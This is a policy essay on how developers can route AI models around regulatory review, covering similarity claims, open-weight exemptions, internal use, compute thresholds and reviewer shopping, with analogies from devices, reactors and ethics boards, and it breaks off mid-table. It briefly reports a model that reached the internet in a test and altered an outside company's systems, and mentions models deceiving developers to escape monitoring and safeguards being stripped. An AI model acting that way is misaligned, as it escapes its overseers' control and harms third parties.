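A different argument is that a model adds little risk if rivals already sell something just as dangerous. The German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they could rely on clauses about this "marginal risk" only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

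### Do similar scores show similar risk?

A low score on a good test is decent evidence that a model lacks an ability, and lower scores on every relevant test are better evidence. But when two models score close together, a small difference on a short test can become a large one on a long task. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps and a model has to get every step right. A model that succeeds at 95% of single steps completes the attack about 8% of the time, and one that succeeds at 97.5% completes it about 28% of the time. A developer might call a 2.5-point difference on a benchmark of single steps minor, but the second model is more than three times as likely to finish the attack. Real attackers can retry failed steps, so the exact figures will differ, but long tasks generally magnify small gains in reliability.

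Benchmarks are also a poor measure of how a model tends to behave or how easily users can get around its safeguards. The third condition is supposed to cover this, but it refers only to known differences. A developer who tests less will know of fewer differences, and no longer has to hire the outside experts who might have found the rest.

Comparisons are harder still between companies. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers measure biological risks with different methods, baselines and reporting formats, and that evaluations have focused on ordinary public release. Evaluations have less consistently covered settings such as trusted-access programmes, where selected users may get a model with fewer restrictions and the same model can pose a different risk. The Code assumes that a developer has sufficient knowledge of a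 model only when the model is its own or the developer has full information about it, so most comparisons will presumably stay within one company. This makes comparisons more consistent but leaves the company in charge of both sides.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that regulators who see only results miss how developers decided what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Nothing compels developers to disclose these as decisions. A claim that a changed product is similar to the approved one involves many such choices, such as which benchmarks are "relevant". The AI Office has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations since August 2026, so it could rerun a doubtful comparison with tests the developer did not choose.

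Whether similar scores are enough to exempt a new model from another outside evaluation depends on how it differs from the reference model. If it is a smaller version of the reference, with the same safeguards and clearly lower scores on every benchmark, another evaluation would probably be a waste. If it comes from a new training run and scores just below the reference, the scores alone shouldn't exempt it, because a new run can change many things that the benchmarks don't measure.

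### What AI could borrow from devices and aircraft

The rule that only the version the FDA reviewed can be a predicate would be easy to apply to AI. An AI developer can keep the reference model's weights and run both models on the same tests, which is far easier than finding a hip implant from 1970 and putting it in a patient for comparison. The rule would stop a series of minor increases from adding up, but it would require one more round of light testing per release.

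It would also help to apply the latest standards by default, as aviation does. A reference model that outsiders evaluated two years ago may have passed tests that every current model passes. The developer should have to show that the new model is similar to the reference on current tests, and that the reference would still pass the full assessment today.

Plans approved in advance would only partly work for general AI models. They work for stroke software because its purpose is narrow and the manufacturer can say beforehand what a bad result would look like. A developer could write a similar plan for routine updates to a general model, with fixed limits on specified dangerous abilities and a duty to stop if any update exceeds them. Such a plan wouldn't make sense for a new large training run, because nobody can fully predict the result, which is part of the reason for evaluating it.

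The Code is already stricter than US device law when a reference model loses its status. The developer has six months to find another reference or complete the assessment it skipped. But six months is a long time for a product that a company can restrict in an afternoon. A shorter limit would be reasonable where the reference lost its status because of a danger that the newer model probably shares.

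The MAX case also suggests giving every reviewer the same current description of the product. One part of the FAA knew that Boeing had extended MCAS, while another part made its decision without knowing. An AI company might likewise give its evaluators a description of a model from before a late round of training and give the AI Office one from after it. A dated log of changes, shared with both, would make the difference easy to spot.

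People also monitor devices and aircraft for problems after release. Joint registries in Australia and Britain revealed how often the ASR was failing because surgeons recorded each repeat operation and the implant involved. Monitoring is weaker for AI because many people who misuse a model hide it, and victims of an attack may never learn which model the attacker used. Giving outside evaluators access after release would partly make up for that. Under the Code, however, a developer can deny them access to models it has declared similar, which would make a wrong declaration harder for outsiders to discover.

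## Can the form or place of release take a model out of review?

Some reviews apply only to certain kinds of release. A company may need a review to sell access to a model, but not to publish the weights or keep the model for its own staff. The US government's testing programme for advanced models, for example, reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Such gaps are easier to use than the routes that depend on a label or an earlier approval, because the developer doesn't have to argue about what the system is.

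### A voluntary programme with unpublished limits

President Trump set up the programme on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order tells agencies to develop a classified measure of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", a group meant to include operators of critical infrastructure. The government's period of early access therefore ends when the first outside partner gets the model, which may be well before public release.

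The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing, so officials can't refuse a release under it. Companies still have reasons to take part. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that executives thought skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety problems came to light afterwards. The government had also just used export controls to cut off two of Anthropic's models.

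Officials finished the detailed framework by their 1 August deadline and discussed it with companies three days later. They had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then, more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House had previewed it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

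A developer that hasn't seen the framework can't tell whether its model is covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model". The programme could miss dangerous models if the criteria are too narrow or major developers decline to join. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) adds that outsiders don't know when the 30 days start or what happens when they end. She suggests publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review while keeping the tests classified. Export controls on encryption worked this way for decades, with public limits on key length and secret methods of assessment.

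The order doesn't mention open-weight models either, and their exemption is known only from reporters' anonymous sources. Ramkumar's sources described a framework that covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking capabilities. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who confirmed the exemption, and The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that it extends to Chinese models. Since three newsrooms reported much the same thing, the exemption is probably real, but its exact wording could matter a lot because a company might, for example, publish an older version's weights and claim that the whole family of models is open.

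### What happened to Muse Spark

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 was no reason to exempt it from the testing that version 1.1 needed. Version 1.1 was a closed model, and Meta began selling access to it on 9 July. During a cybersecurity test, a mistake by the testing firm Irregular let the model reach the internet, where it altered an outside company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August.

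Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported on 10 August that Meta had promised to release the 1.2 weights within a few weeks. About nine weeks later, on 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which is based on version 1.2 with extra safety training, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the technology site SiliconANGLE.

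Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the company tested Muse Spark Open for the most severe risks under its own framework and found that it met the thresholds for release. Meta published detailed results on release day but left the full evaluation report for later. The announcement doesn't mention any government testing. Anyone can now download the weights, so if the full report reveals a problem, Meta can do little about the copies people already have.

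This doesn't show that Meta opened the weights to escape a review. Version 1.1 came out before the framework existed, and Ramkumar's sources thought that Meta might not have to submit its closed models either, because they weren't among the most powerful. If so, the government wouldn't have reviewed version 1.2 even if Meta had kept it closed. Meta also keeps its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gave security and performance as the reasons for generally not opening the most advanced technology. But keeping Muse Wonder closed is Meta's choice, and as far as anyone has reported, the exemption would still apply if Meta published Muse Wonder's weights.

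### Should open-weight models be exempt?

Part of the case for the exemption is economic. Open-weight models let small companies adapt a capable system to their own needs and run it on their own machines, and supporters such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that they also improve security. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, defended a flexible framework and warned that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. A US review could also put American open models at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, whose developers have little reason to volunteer. (Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, so its view isn't disinterested.)

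Another argument is practical. Users can strip the safeguards out of an open model, sometimes within minutes, so a reviewer who tests the model with its safeguards in place learns little about the version criminals will use. MacCarthy describes a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed that answered a question about making poliovirus to start a pandemic. But he replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers.

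That reply is weaker than it needs to be, because the company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse and cut off the users responsible. A better reply is that the US programme measures hacking ability, which remains when the safeguards are gone. A reviewer can remove the safeguards and then test what the model can do. This test matters most for an open-weight model, and it has to happen before the developer publishes the weights.

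A review before publication would also give defenders time. Under the order's plan, trusted partners get a model early so they can find and fix flaws in their networks before attackers have the same tool. A developer could do this with an open model by letting the partners use it on the developer's servers for a month before publishing the weights. That month would benefit the partners more than it would with a closed model, because nobody can withdraw an open model if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

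Enforcement is the hardest problem. A review with any force has to keep people from using a model that fails, but copies of published weights spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy argues that a ban could still reach the sites that host weights and the cloud companies that run them, and would make a banned model unattractive to ordinary businesses. He is probably right about businesses, but a ban would do less to stop a determined attacker, who needs only one copy and suitable hardware, which for Muse Spark Open is two high-end desktop computers.

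These difficulties are much smaller before a US company publishes a model, when only the company has a copy and the government knows where to find it. The difficulties are a good reason to expect little from a review of Chinese models, whose developers can publish without US approval. MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of access to the US market and seek an agreement with China. Even without either measure, reviewing American models before release would have some value, but less if an equally dangerous Chinese model were already available.

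The exemption is therefore hard to justify on safety grounds. It makes sense for models well below the capability level that triggers review, but those models would be outside the programme anyway. For a model above that level, publishing the weights increases the risk but weakens the review. The EU, by contrast, applies its full duties to any model with systemic risk, whatever its licence.

### The autumn accord

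A second voluntary arrangement does not separate open models from closed ones, at least in the reported terms. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new term for AI. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it, the companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) agreed to four layers of control:

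- monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord covers more dangers than the June order, including biological and chemical ones, and it starts to apply during training. Its terms would have covered Muse Spark Open, but it gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a release. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't seem to apply to the rest of the industry.

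After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the signatories had agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (CNA, 2026). They are also to announce, by the same date, a process for making sure that models do not get into other systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then. It is too early to tell whether any auditor will find fault with a signatory, or whether the public would hear about it if one did.

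A government report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due at about the same time. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, and according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it has 120 days to deliver the report.

### Models that never leave the company

A developer can also avoid a review required at release by not releasing the model. This may be a responsible decision. If Marlow, the invented company, keeps Tern for its own engineers, no customer can use it to attack a hospital. But internal use still carries dangers, such as theft of the weights and misuse by staff.

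Executive Order 14409 does not apply here because its time limit is counted back from a release to outsiders. State and EU laws go somewhat further.

| Law | Before the model goes to outsiders | While only the developer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Public transparency report | Published framework must cover internal risks; regular summaries go to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Similar to California |
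| EU AI Act | Full duties for models with systemic risk | None for "purely internal" use, under conditions |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or use it "extensively internally". The company must send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It must also report certain incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

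These duties are useful, but they would not require Marlow to publish a report on Tern before its engineers started using it, or allow the state to make them wait. The law also doesn't define "internal use" or "extensively". A hundred engineers using Tern all day would presumably count as extensive use. It's less clear whether one automated research project would count if it ran thousands of copies with hardly any people involved, although that may well be the more dangerous case. Marlow decides what counts and describes its decision in a framework it writes itself.

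New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 defined "deploy" to include using a model as well as making it available to others, with exceptions for developing and testing it. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, which counts only third-party access as deployment. Under the earlier wording, Marlow could have argued that its engineers were still "developing" Tern, so the outcome would have depended largely on how broadly courts read the exceptions.

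The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin, in principle, when a company puts a model on the market. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, building the model into one of the company's own products also counts as putting it on the market. The duties don't apply to a model that the company uses only for internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

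The word "essential" is not defined, and most of the important cases could depend on its meaning. Suppose Marlow uses Tern to write the code for Wren and to produce the data that trains it. Customers never touch Tern, but they might not have Wren without it. A regulator could reasonably call Tern essential. Marlow could reply that human programmers would have built Wren eventually, so Tern only saved time. Kwon and Casper, who compared the EU and US rules on internal deployment, identify such unclear scope as one way internal systems can escape oversight. They also warn that regulators may not know such systems exist.

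Oversight is stronger for a model that a company intends to sell in Europe. The European Commission expects the developer to assess risks from the start of the main training run, so the assessment covers any internal use before the sale. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the computation threshold. Neither applies to a model that the company never intends to sell in Europe.

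US law may change. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would let the government halt dangerous deployments. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems do most of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). That rule would apply to this internal use whether or not the company released the result.

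### Staying below the line

Many of these duties depend on how much computation was used to train the model. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. De Mooy explains that this measure is attractive because regulators can measure it, developers know it before training starts, and it is associated with expensive hardware. But developers can plan their training to stay under a threshold, and better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. Further training can also make a model more capable at little cost.

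The computation used to train a model is only loosely tied to its size. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model learns from. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* gives Muse Spark Open 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Counting only the active parameters, the model would cross the EU's threshold after about 40 trillion tokens and California's after about 400 trillion. A model that used all 816 billion every time would cross the EU's threshold after only about 2 trillion. Developers choose this design because it saves money, so it isn't evasion, but it also means that a very capable model may fall below the legal thresholds.

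Distillation can take a model much further below the threshold. Suppose Tern, with 100 billion active parameters, generates a trillion tokens of training material. At about two operations per parameter for each token, that takes 2 × 10^23 operations. Training a smaller model with 20 billion parameters on this material takes another 1.2 × 10^23. Under the EU's guidelines, the computation spent on generating training data counts, but the total is still only about 3% of the threshold. It would cross the threshold only if Tern's own training counted as well. The smaller model won't match Tern at everything, but if Marlow chose the material to teach hacking, the model might come close in the one capability that worried the regulator.

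The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. California gives no agency that power. Its Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them.

Revenue thresholds have a different weakness. SB 53's heaviest duties, including the framework and the summaries on internal use, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same figure. The threshold is meant to spare small companies, and California counts affiliates' revenue, so Marlow couldn't escape by moving Tern to a subsidiary. But a company with billions from investors may not sell anything yet. If it trains a powerful model and uses it only for its own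 research, it avoids the public report because it hasn't deployed the model. It also avoids the internal-use duties because it has no revenue. The state might therefore know least about a company whose work is entirely internal. A threshold based on spending as well as revenue would cover such a company.

### Splitting a project

A developer that can't shrink a project may be able to divide it. California's compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so Marlow couldn't stay under the threshold by training one model in two stages. But it could train two separate models with 6 × 10^25 operations each, one to find flaws and one to write attacks, and let customers connect them. Each model would be under the threshold, even though their combined total would exceed it.

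European environmental law has dealt with this problem for decades. An EU directive requires governments to assess projects that are likely to have significant effects on the environment, and it lets them set thresholds for some types of project. Ireland set its thresholds by area, so peat extraction, for example, needed an assessment only from 50 hectares, and planting new forest only from 70. In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96), decided in 1999, the EU Court of Justice held that Ireland had exceeded its discretion by considering size alone, since even a small project can do serious harm if the site is sensitive.

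The Court also held that developers must not be able to defeat the directive by splitting projects. Projects that are likely to have significant effects together can't all escape assessment because each is small. In one example, farmers in the Burren, a limestone region in the west of Ireland, had destroyed stretches of its rock pavement and its archaeological remains bit by bit to make pasture, without any assessment. In another, no peat project had ever been assessed, although machines had greatly increased extraction and Ireland was steadily losing valuable bog.

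The Court did not require proof that anyone had deliberately divided a project. It noted that different developers could plant forests next to one another, each below the threshold, and never need an assessment. The judgment required Ireland to write better rules and did not punish the farmers or foresters. This approach suits AI well, because several companies acting innocently can also produce models that are dangerous in combination.

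Applying the rule to AI models would still be difficult. A map shows whether two forests are adjacent, whereas almost any two models can work together with the right connecting software. A regulator that counted every possible combination would end up reviewing everything. A workable rule might count models together if one developer trained them for a common purpose, sells them together or provides the software that joins them. Marlow's pair would meet all three conditions. The rule would miss a customer who combined models from unrelated companies, and testing each model's abilities with common tools attached would protect better against that.

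The Irish case also supports De Mooy's view that a numerical threshold should serve as a first screen. She would combine it with tests for dangerous capabilities and an analysis of how the developer plans to release the model. The method of release matters for a model roughly as location matters for a forest, so a model of modest size may need a full review if anyone will be able to download it.

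### A different agency for nuclear reactors

Sometimes the government itself opens another channel. In the United States, a company that wants to run a commercial nuclear reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In May 2025 Trump signed several orders giving other departments a larger role. He directed the Energy Department to approve at least three test reactors outside its national laboratories, with the goal of starting a chain reaction in each by 4 July 2026. He also directed the Army to have a reactor running at a domestic base by 30 September 2028. The departments authorise these reactors themselves, without an NRC licence.

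A third order required the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department has tested and shown to work safely. The NRC is to review only the risks from the new use, not those the other department has already addressed. A test reactor can therefore become something like a predicate for a commercial one.

Supporters point to the decline in reactor building in the United States. By the third order's count, the country authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of those the NRC has authorised since have entered commercial operation. Licensing only partly explains the decline. Demand also fell, and the two newest reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, ran far over budget after they had their licence. The Energy Department and its predecessors also have long experience of running experimental reactors. The best argument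 is that a small reactor at a remote site can produce data on a new design that paperwork can't, and the NRC can then make a better decision.

Critics answer that the Energy Department has an interest in the result. Congress created the NRC in 1974 because the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the new route partly restores that arrangement. In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had rewritten its internal safety and security rules for the programme, cut them by about two-thirds and shared them with the companies but not the public. The changes loosened protections for groundwater and raised the radiation dose to a worker that triggers an accident investigation. The department maintained that the reactors would be safe. Some of these changes lowered the standard, although shorter rules aren't necessarily weaker.

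The programme quickly attracted companies, and in August 2025 the Energy Department chose 11 projects from 10 of them. That November one of the companies, Valar Atomics, achieved a chain reaction at almost no power in a test at a Nevada research centre that Los Alamos National Laboratory operates. Such a test confirms calculations about the core but doesn't show how a complete reactor would behave if it lost cooling, which is the sort of question a licence review has to settle.

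In January 2022 the NRC rejected an application from Oklo, one of the chosen companies, for its Aurora reactor because the company had not supplied enough information on possible accidents and safety systems. Oklo has since joined the Energy Department's programme. This is weaker evidence of shopping for an easier reviewer than it first appears, because the NRC never found the design unsafe and left Oklo free to apply again, and the planned reactor has grown from 1.5 megawatts of electricity to 75, so it is hardly the same system. The larger size also makes the old questions about accidents more important, and a reviewer at either agency should expect full answers.

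Under the test for evasion, a company has a safety reason to use the Energy Department's route for an experimental reactor, because a small, isolated reactor endangers fewer people and produces evidence. That reason doesn't apply to a commercial plant near a town. For such a plant, the NRC should accept the department's data but judge for itself what they prove, and the third order discourages that independent judgment. An equivalent rule for AI would let a developer sell a model to the public without anyone reviewing again the risks already tested for its use on a closed military network.

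## What stops a developer from trying another reviewer after a refusal?

If a developer can take the same system to another reviewer, a refusal mostly just delays it. Suppose each reviewer takes three months and wrongly approves one unsafe system in five, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that keeps submitting an unsafe system has a 59% chance of approval within a year and waits 15 months on average. It may accept that delay for a model that will earn money for years.

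Banning second applications would be the simplest rule, but it would make every mistaken refusal permanent. A reviewer may misread the evidence, lack the right expertise or work for an institution with its own reasons to refuse. A second opinion is justified in such cases, as long as the new reviewer knows about the refusal and the reasons for it. Otherwise, the new reviewer may miss the danger that the first one found.

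### Notified bodies for medical devices

EU law on medical devices lets manufacturers choose their reviewer but is meant to keep reviewers informed. Before a company can sell a riskier device, such as a heart valve, a reviewer called a notified body must certify it. Article 53 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation lets the company apply to any notified body whose authorisation covers that type of device. There were 51 such bodies in 2025, according to a European Commission proposal on the website of the Council of the European Union.

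The company can't apply to two notified bodies at once and accept the more favorable decision. If the first refuses, the company may apply to a second, but it must tell the second about the refusal. If it withdraws its application before a decision, perhaps because it expects a refusal from the reviewers' questions, it must declare the withdrawal to the next notified body, and the one it left must inform all the others through a shared electronic system. Under Article 56, notified bodies also record refused certificates in that system, where the public can see them.

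The rule on withdrawals matters because an experienced applicant will often expect a refusal and withdraw first. Reviewers also notify each other, which makes lying risky because the new reviewer doesn't have to rely on the company's declaration.

If a company and its notified body disagree about a device's risk class, the authority in the company's home country decides, so the company can't settle the dispute by changing reviewers either.

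Article 53 requires notice that a company withdrew, but not an account of what the reviewers had found. The second notified body doesn't have to explain why it reached a different conclusion from the first. A company can also sound out several notified bodies informally before applying to any of them, and Article 53 doesn't cover those conversations.

It's hard to tell how well the rules work, partly because the part of the electronic system that holds certificates became compulsory only in May 2026, nine years after the EU adopted the regulation. When the regulation took effect, there were so few notified bodies that manufacturers had trouble finding one. That shortage probably did more than Article 53 to discourage them from trying a second notified body after a refusal. Now that refusals go into a public register, researchers should eventually be able to count how often a second notified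 body approves what the first refused.

### What the AI Act leaves out

Notified bodies have a smaller role under the AI Act, mainly reviewing biometric systems such as face recognition. Under *Annex VII* of the Act, the provider applies to a notified body of its choice and declares in writing that it has not lodged "the same application" with any other. *Article 45* requires notified bodies to tell each other and their national authority about certificates they refuse.

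| Situation | Medical devices | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Applying to two notified bodies at once | Banned | Applicant declares that it has not done so |
| Earlier refusal | Applicant must disclose it | No separate duty to disclose it |
| Application withdrawn before a decision | Applicant must disclose it, and the notified body must inform the others | No separate duty to disclose it, and no required notice to the others |
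| Record of refusals | Open to the public | Shared with the authority and other notified bodies |

The declaration is either too strict or too weak, depending on what counts as the same application. Read literally, it would stop a provider from ever taking an unchanged file to a second notified body, even after a plainly mistaken refusal. The provider could still appeal, because the Act requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions. On a looser reading, a provider that rewrites a few pages of its technical documents could argue that it is making a new application, and then sign the declaration without mentioning the refusal.

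The second notified body should still learn of the first body's refusal. Article 45 goes further than Article 53 in one respect, because it also requires notified bodies that assess similar AI systems to share relevant information on the issues behind negative results. The second body could therefore learn what went wrong in the first review.

The larger omission in Article 45 is that it doesn't clearly cover withdrawn applications. Suppose a company makes software that picks out banned fans in a stadium crowd, and a notified body finds that it often accuses the wrong people. Every other notified body would hear about a refusal, but if the company withdraws its application the day before, there is no refusal to report. Article 45 might be read generously to count the failed tests as a negative result, but a notified body worried about confidentiality would probably not risk sharing them.

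The Act is better at specifying what must change before a provider reapplies, at least for one kind of failure. If a system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying for a new assessment, and the notified body must explain what was wrong with the data. Annex VII has no similar rule for other failures, although the notified body must always give detailed reasons for a refusal.

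If the company qualifies for the Act's internal checks, it might also be able to assess the software itself after a notified body refuses approval, since neither Annex VII nor Article 45 prevents it from switching. The national authority would know about the refusal and could investigate, but by then the software might already be in use. A sensible rule would let a provider choose between the two procedures only once, before applying.

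Lawmakers could copy the two missing duties from the device rules with little effort, and they still have time to do it before the high-risk duties begin.

### When the AI Office arranges the assessment

Providers of some systems can no longer freely choose their notified body. The European Union's Digital Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for outside assessments of high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the assessment to a notified body acting on its behalf. If that body does the work badly, the Commission can immediately withdraw the assessment from it.

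Under this arrangement, the provider still pays the notified body directly but can't punish a harsh report by taking its next system elsewhere. Because the notified body depends on the Commission for more of this work, it should have less to fear from refusing a system and more to fear from passing a bad one.

The reason given in the recitals is that these systems need a way onto the EU market. The loss of choice could be a side effect, and lawmakers may not have considered reviewer shopping.

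The change is also narrow. It leaves out AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, and some systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. It will mainly affect biometric systems. The rule covers the whole corporate group, so a company can't escape it by putting its model in one subsidiary and its face-recognition software in another. But a company that builds the same software on somebody else's model can still pick its own notified body. And if a provider is allowed to check its own system and chooses to, the AI Office has no outside assessment to arrange.

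### Ethics boards and a rule the FDA dropped

In the United States, most medical research on people needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that weighs the risks to participants and checks that they will give informed consent. Some boards belong to universities or hospitals, while others are independent businesses that charge for reviews. In 1998 the health department's inspector general reported hearing of "a few situations" in which researchers unhappy with one board had switched to another without telling the new board about the first. The inspector general recommended requiring researchers and the companies sponsoring them to disclose earlier reviews.

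The FDA asked for comments on such a rule in March 2002. Its notice, *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), pointed out that the inspector general had objected only to second boards being unaware of the first board's concerns, not to second reviews themselves. In the notice's example of how disclosure could help, one board might refuse a study because a member knows of animal experiments suggesting a greater risk than the consent form describes, and a second board without that expertise would benefit from hearing about that concern.

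But the FDA also saw a danger that disclosure might lead a board to follow a famous university board's poor decision "defensively" and turn down a good study. Disclosure works best when it includes the reasons for a decision, but boards generally didn't have to record their reasons for approving a study.

The FDA also wasn't sure whether a board that asked for large changes without refusing a study had made an unfavourable decision. It was unclear whether researchers had to mention that a board had turned down a colleague's identical study, if they knew about it. The FDA would also have trouble enforcing the rule, since nobody had to tell the agency about the earlier review.

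The FDA withdrew the proposal in January 2006. Most of the 55 comments it had received came from people who had little or no first-hand knowledge of shopping and didn't think it was a significant problem. Many commenters worried that exchanging information would add to boards' work and delay studies without protecting anyone. The federal office that oversees research on human subjects also had no reason to believe that shopping happened regularly. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2006), the FDA concluded that shopping either didn't occur or wasn't serious enough to justify a rule.

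This was weak evidence for that conclusion. The FDA was right that nobody had shown the problem to be common, but it had mostly asked people who couldn't have seen it. A board can't know that a sponsor is shopping if nobody tells it about an earlier refusal, and the sponsors who did know had little reason to write to the FDA about it.

### A fake device and three real boards

The GAO, Congress's auditor, tested the boards between January 2008 and March 2009. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that investigators had invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They based the study plan on material from the internet and kept parts of the plan vague. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices.

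The investigators then approached three independent boards, chosen because they seemed to require less initial paperwork than others. Two asked for evidence the investigators couldn't provide, such as the results of animal tests mentioned in the study plan. A manager at one called the plan "awful", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The third board asked for a consent form in simpler language and then approved the study unanimously. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The board did not assess the risk further because the investigators claimed that the FDA had cleared the device as substantially equivalent to an existing one. A quick search of the FDA's database would have turned up no such clearance.

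Three boards are too few to estimate what share of all boards would have approved the study, especially since the GAO picked ones with light paperwork. But a sponsor looking for an easy approval would pick boards in much the same way. A real company could have used the one approval the GAO got to begin testing on people, whatever the other two boards thought.

The GAO also set up a fake board and advertised "Fast Approval!" One real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. The health department registered the fake board without checking whether it existed. Three employees handled about 300 registrations a month, along with 300 applications from research organisations.

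A rule requiring sponsors to disclose earlier reviews would not have stopped the fake company, which lied about everything else. It would have worked better against a real company that wanted an easier review but didn't want to risk making a false statement. To catch sponsors that lie, the boards would have to tell each other about refusals, as notified bodies do.

The approving board was Coast IRB in Colorado. In a statement quoted in ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*, the board said it had relied on its members' professional credentials and was reforming its reviews. Coast announced its closure in April 2009, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. Few boards are tested this way. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) counted about 2,300 boards in the United States, and one of the agencies that oversee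 them aimed to conduct only three or four routine inspections a year.

There is a case for letting researchers choose their board. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that independent boards compete on speed and service under the same rules as university boards, and are less exposed to a university's internal politics. Since 2018, studies funded by the National Institutes of Health and run at several sites have had to use a single board. This avoids a lot of duplicated work, but it also lets one lenient board approve a study for every site, where previously each site's board could have refused it for that site's patients.

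Developers that hire outside evaluators for their AI models are in a similar position to those sponsors. Under the White House accord, for example, each company hires its own auditor, and the reported terms don't require it to disclose that it dismissed an earlier one.

### How the FDA changed the question for aducanumab

Sometimes the reviewer changes the approval channel. When Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, was at serious risk of rejection under the FDA's ordinary standard, the agency moved it to an easier one.

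Ordinary approval requires substantial evidence that a drug helps patients. Accelerated approval, which is for serious conditions, can rest on a surrogate endpoint, such as a scan or blood test result, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company then has to confirm the benefit in a further trial. Aducanumab clears amyloid plaque, a build-up of protein in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, but it was unclear whether this slows their decline.

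Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an independent analysis predicted failure. When Biogen examined the complete data, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined about 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit. That June, Biogen and the FDA formed a working group to study the results. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the two in the year from July 2019.

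In November 2020 the FDA presented the evidence to an advisory committee of outside experts. Biogen and the FDA wrote the briefing document together, although the FDA's own statisticians had doubts about the data. The committee voted on four questions:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
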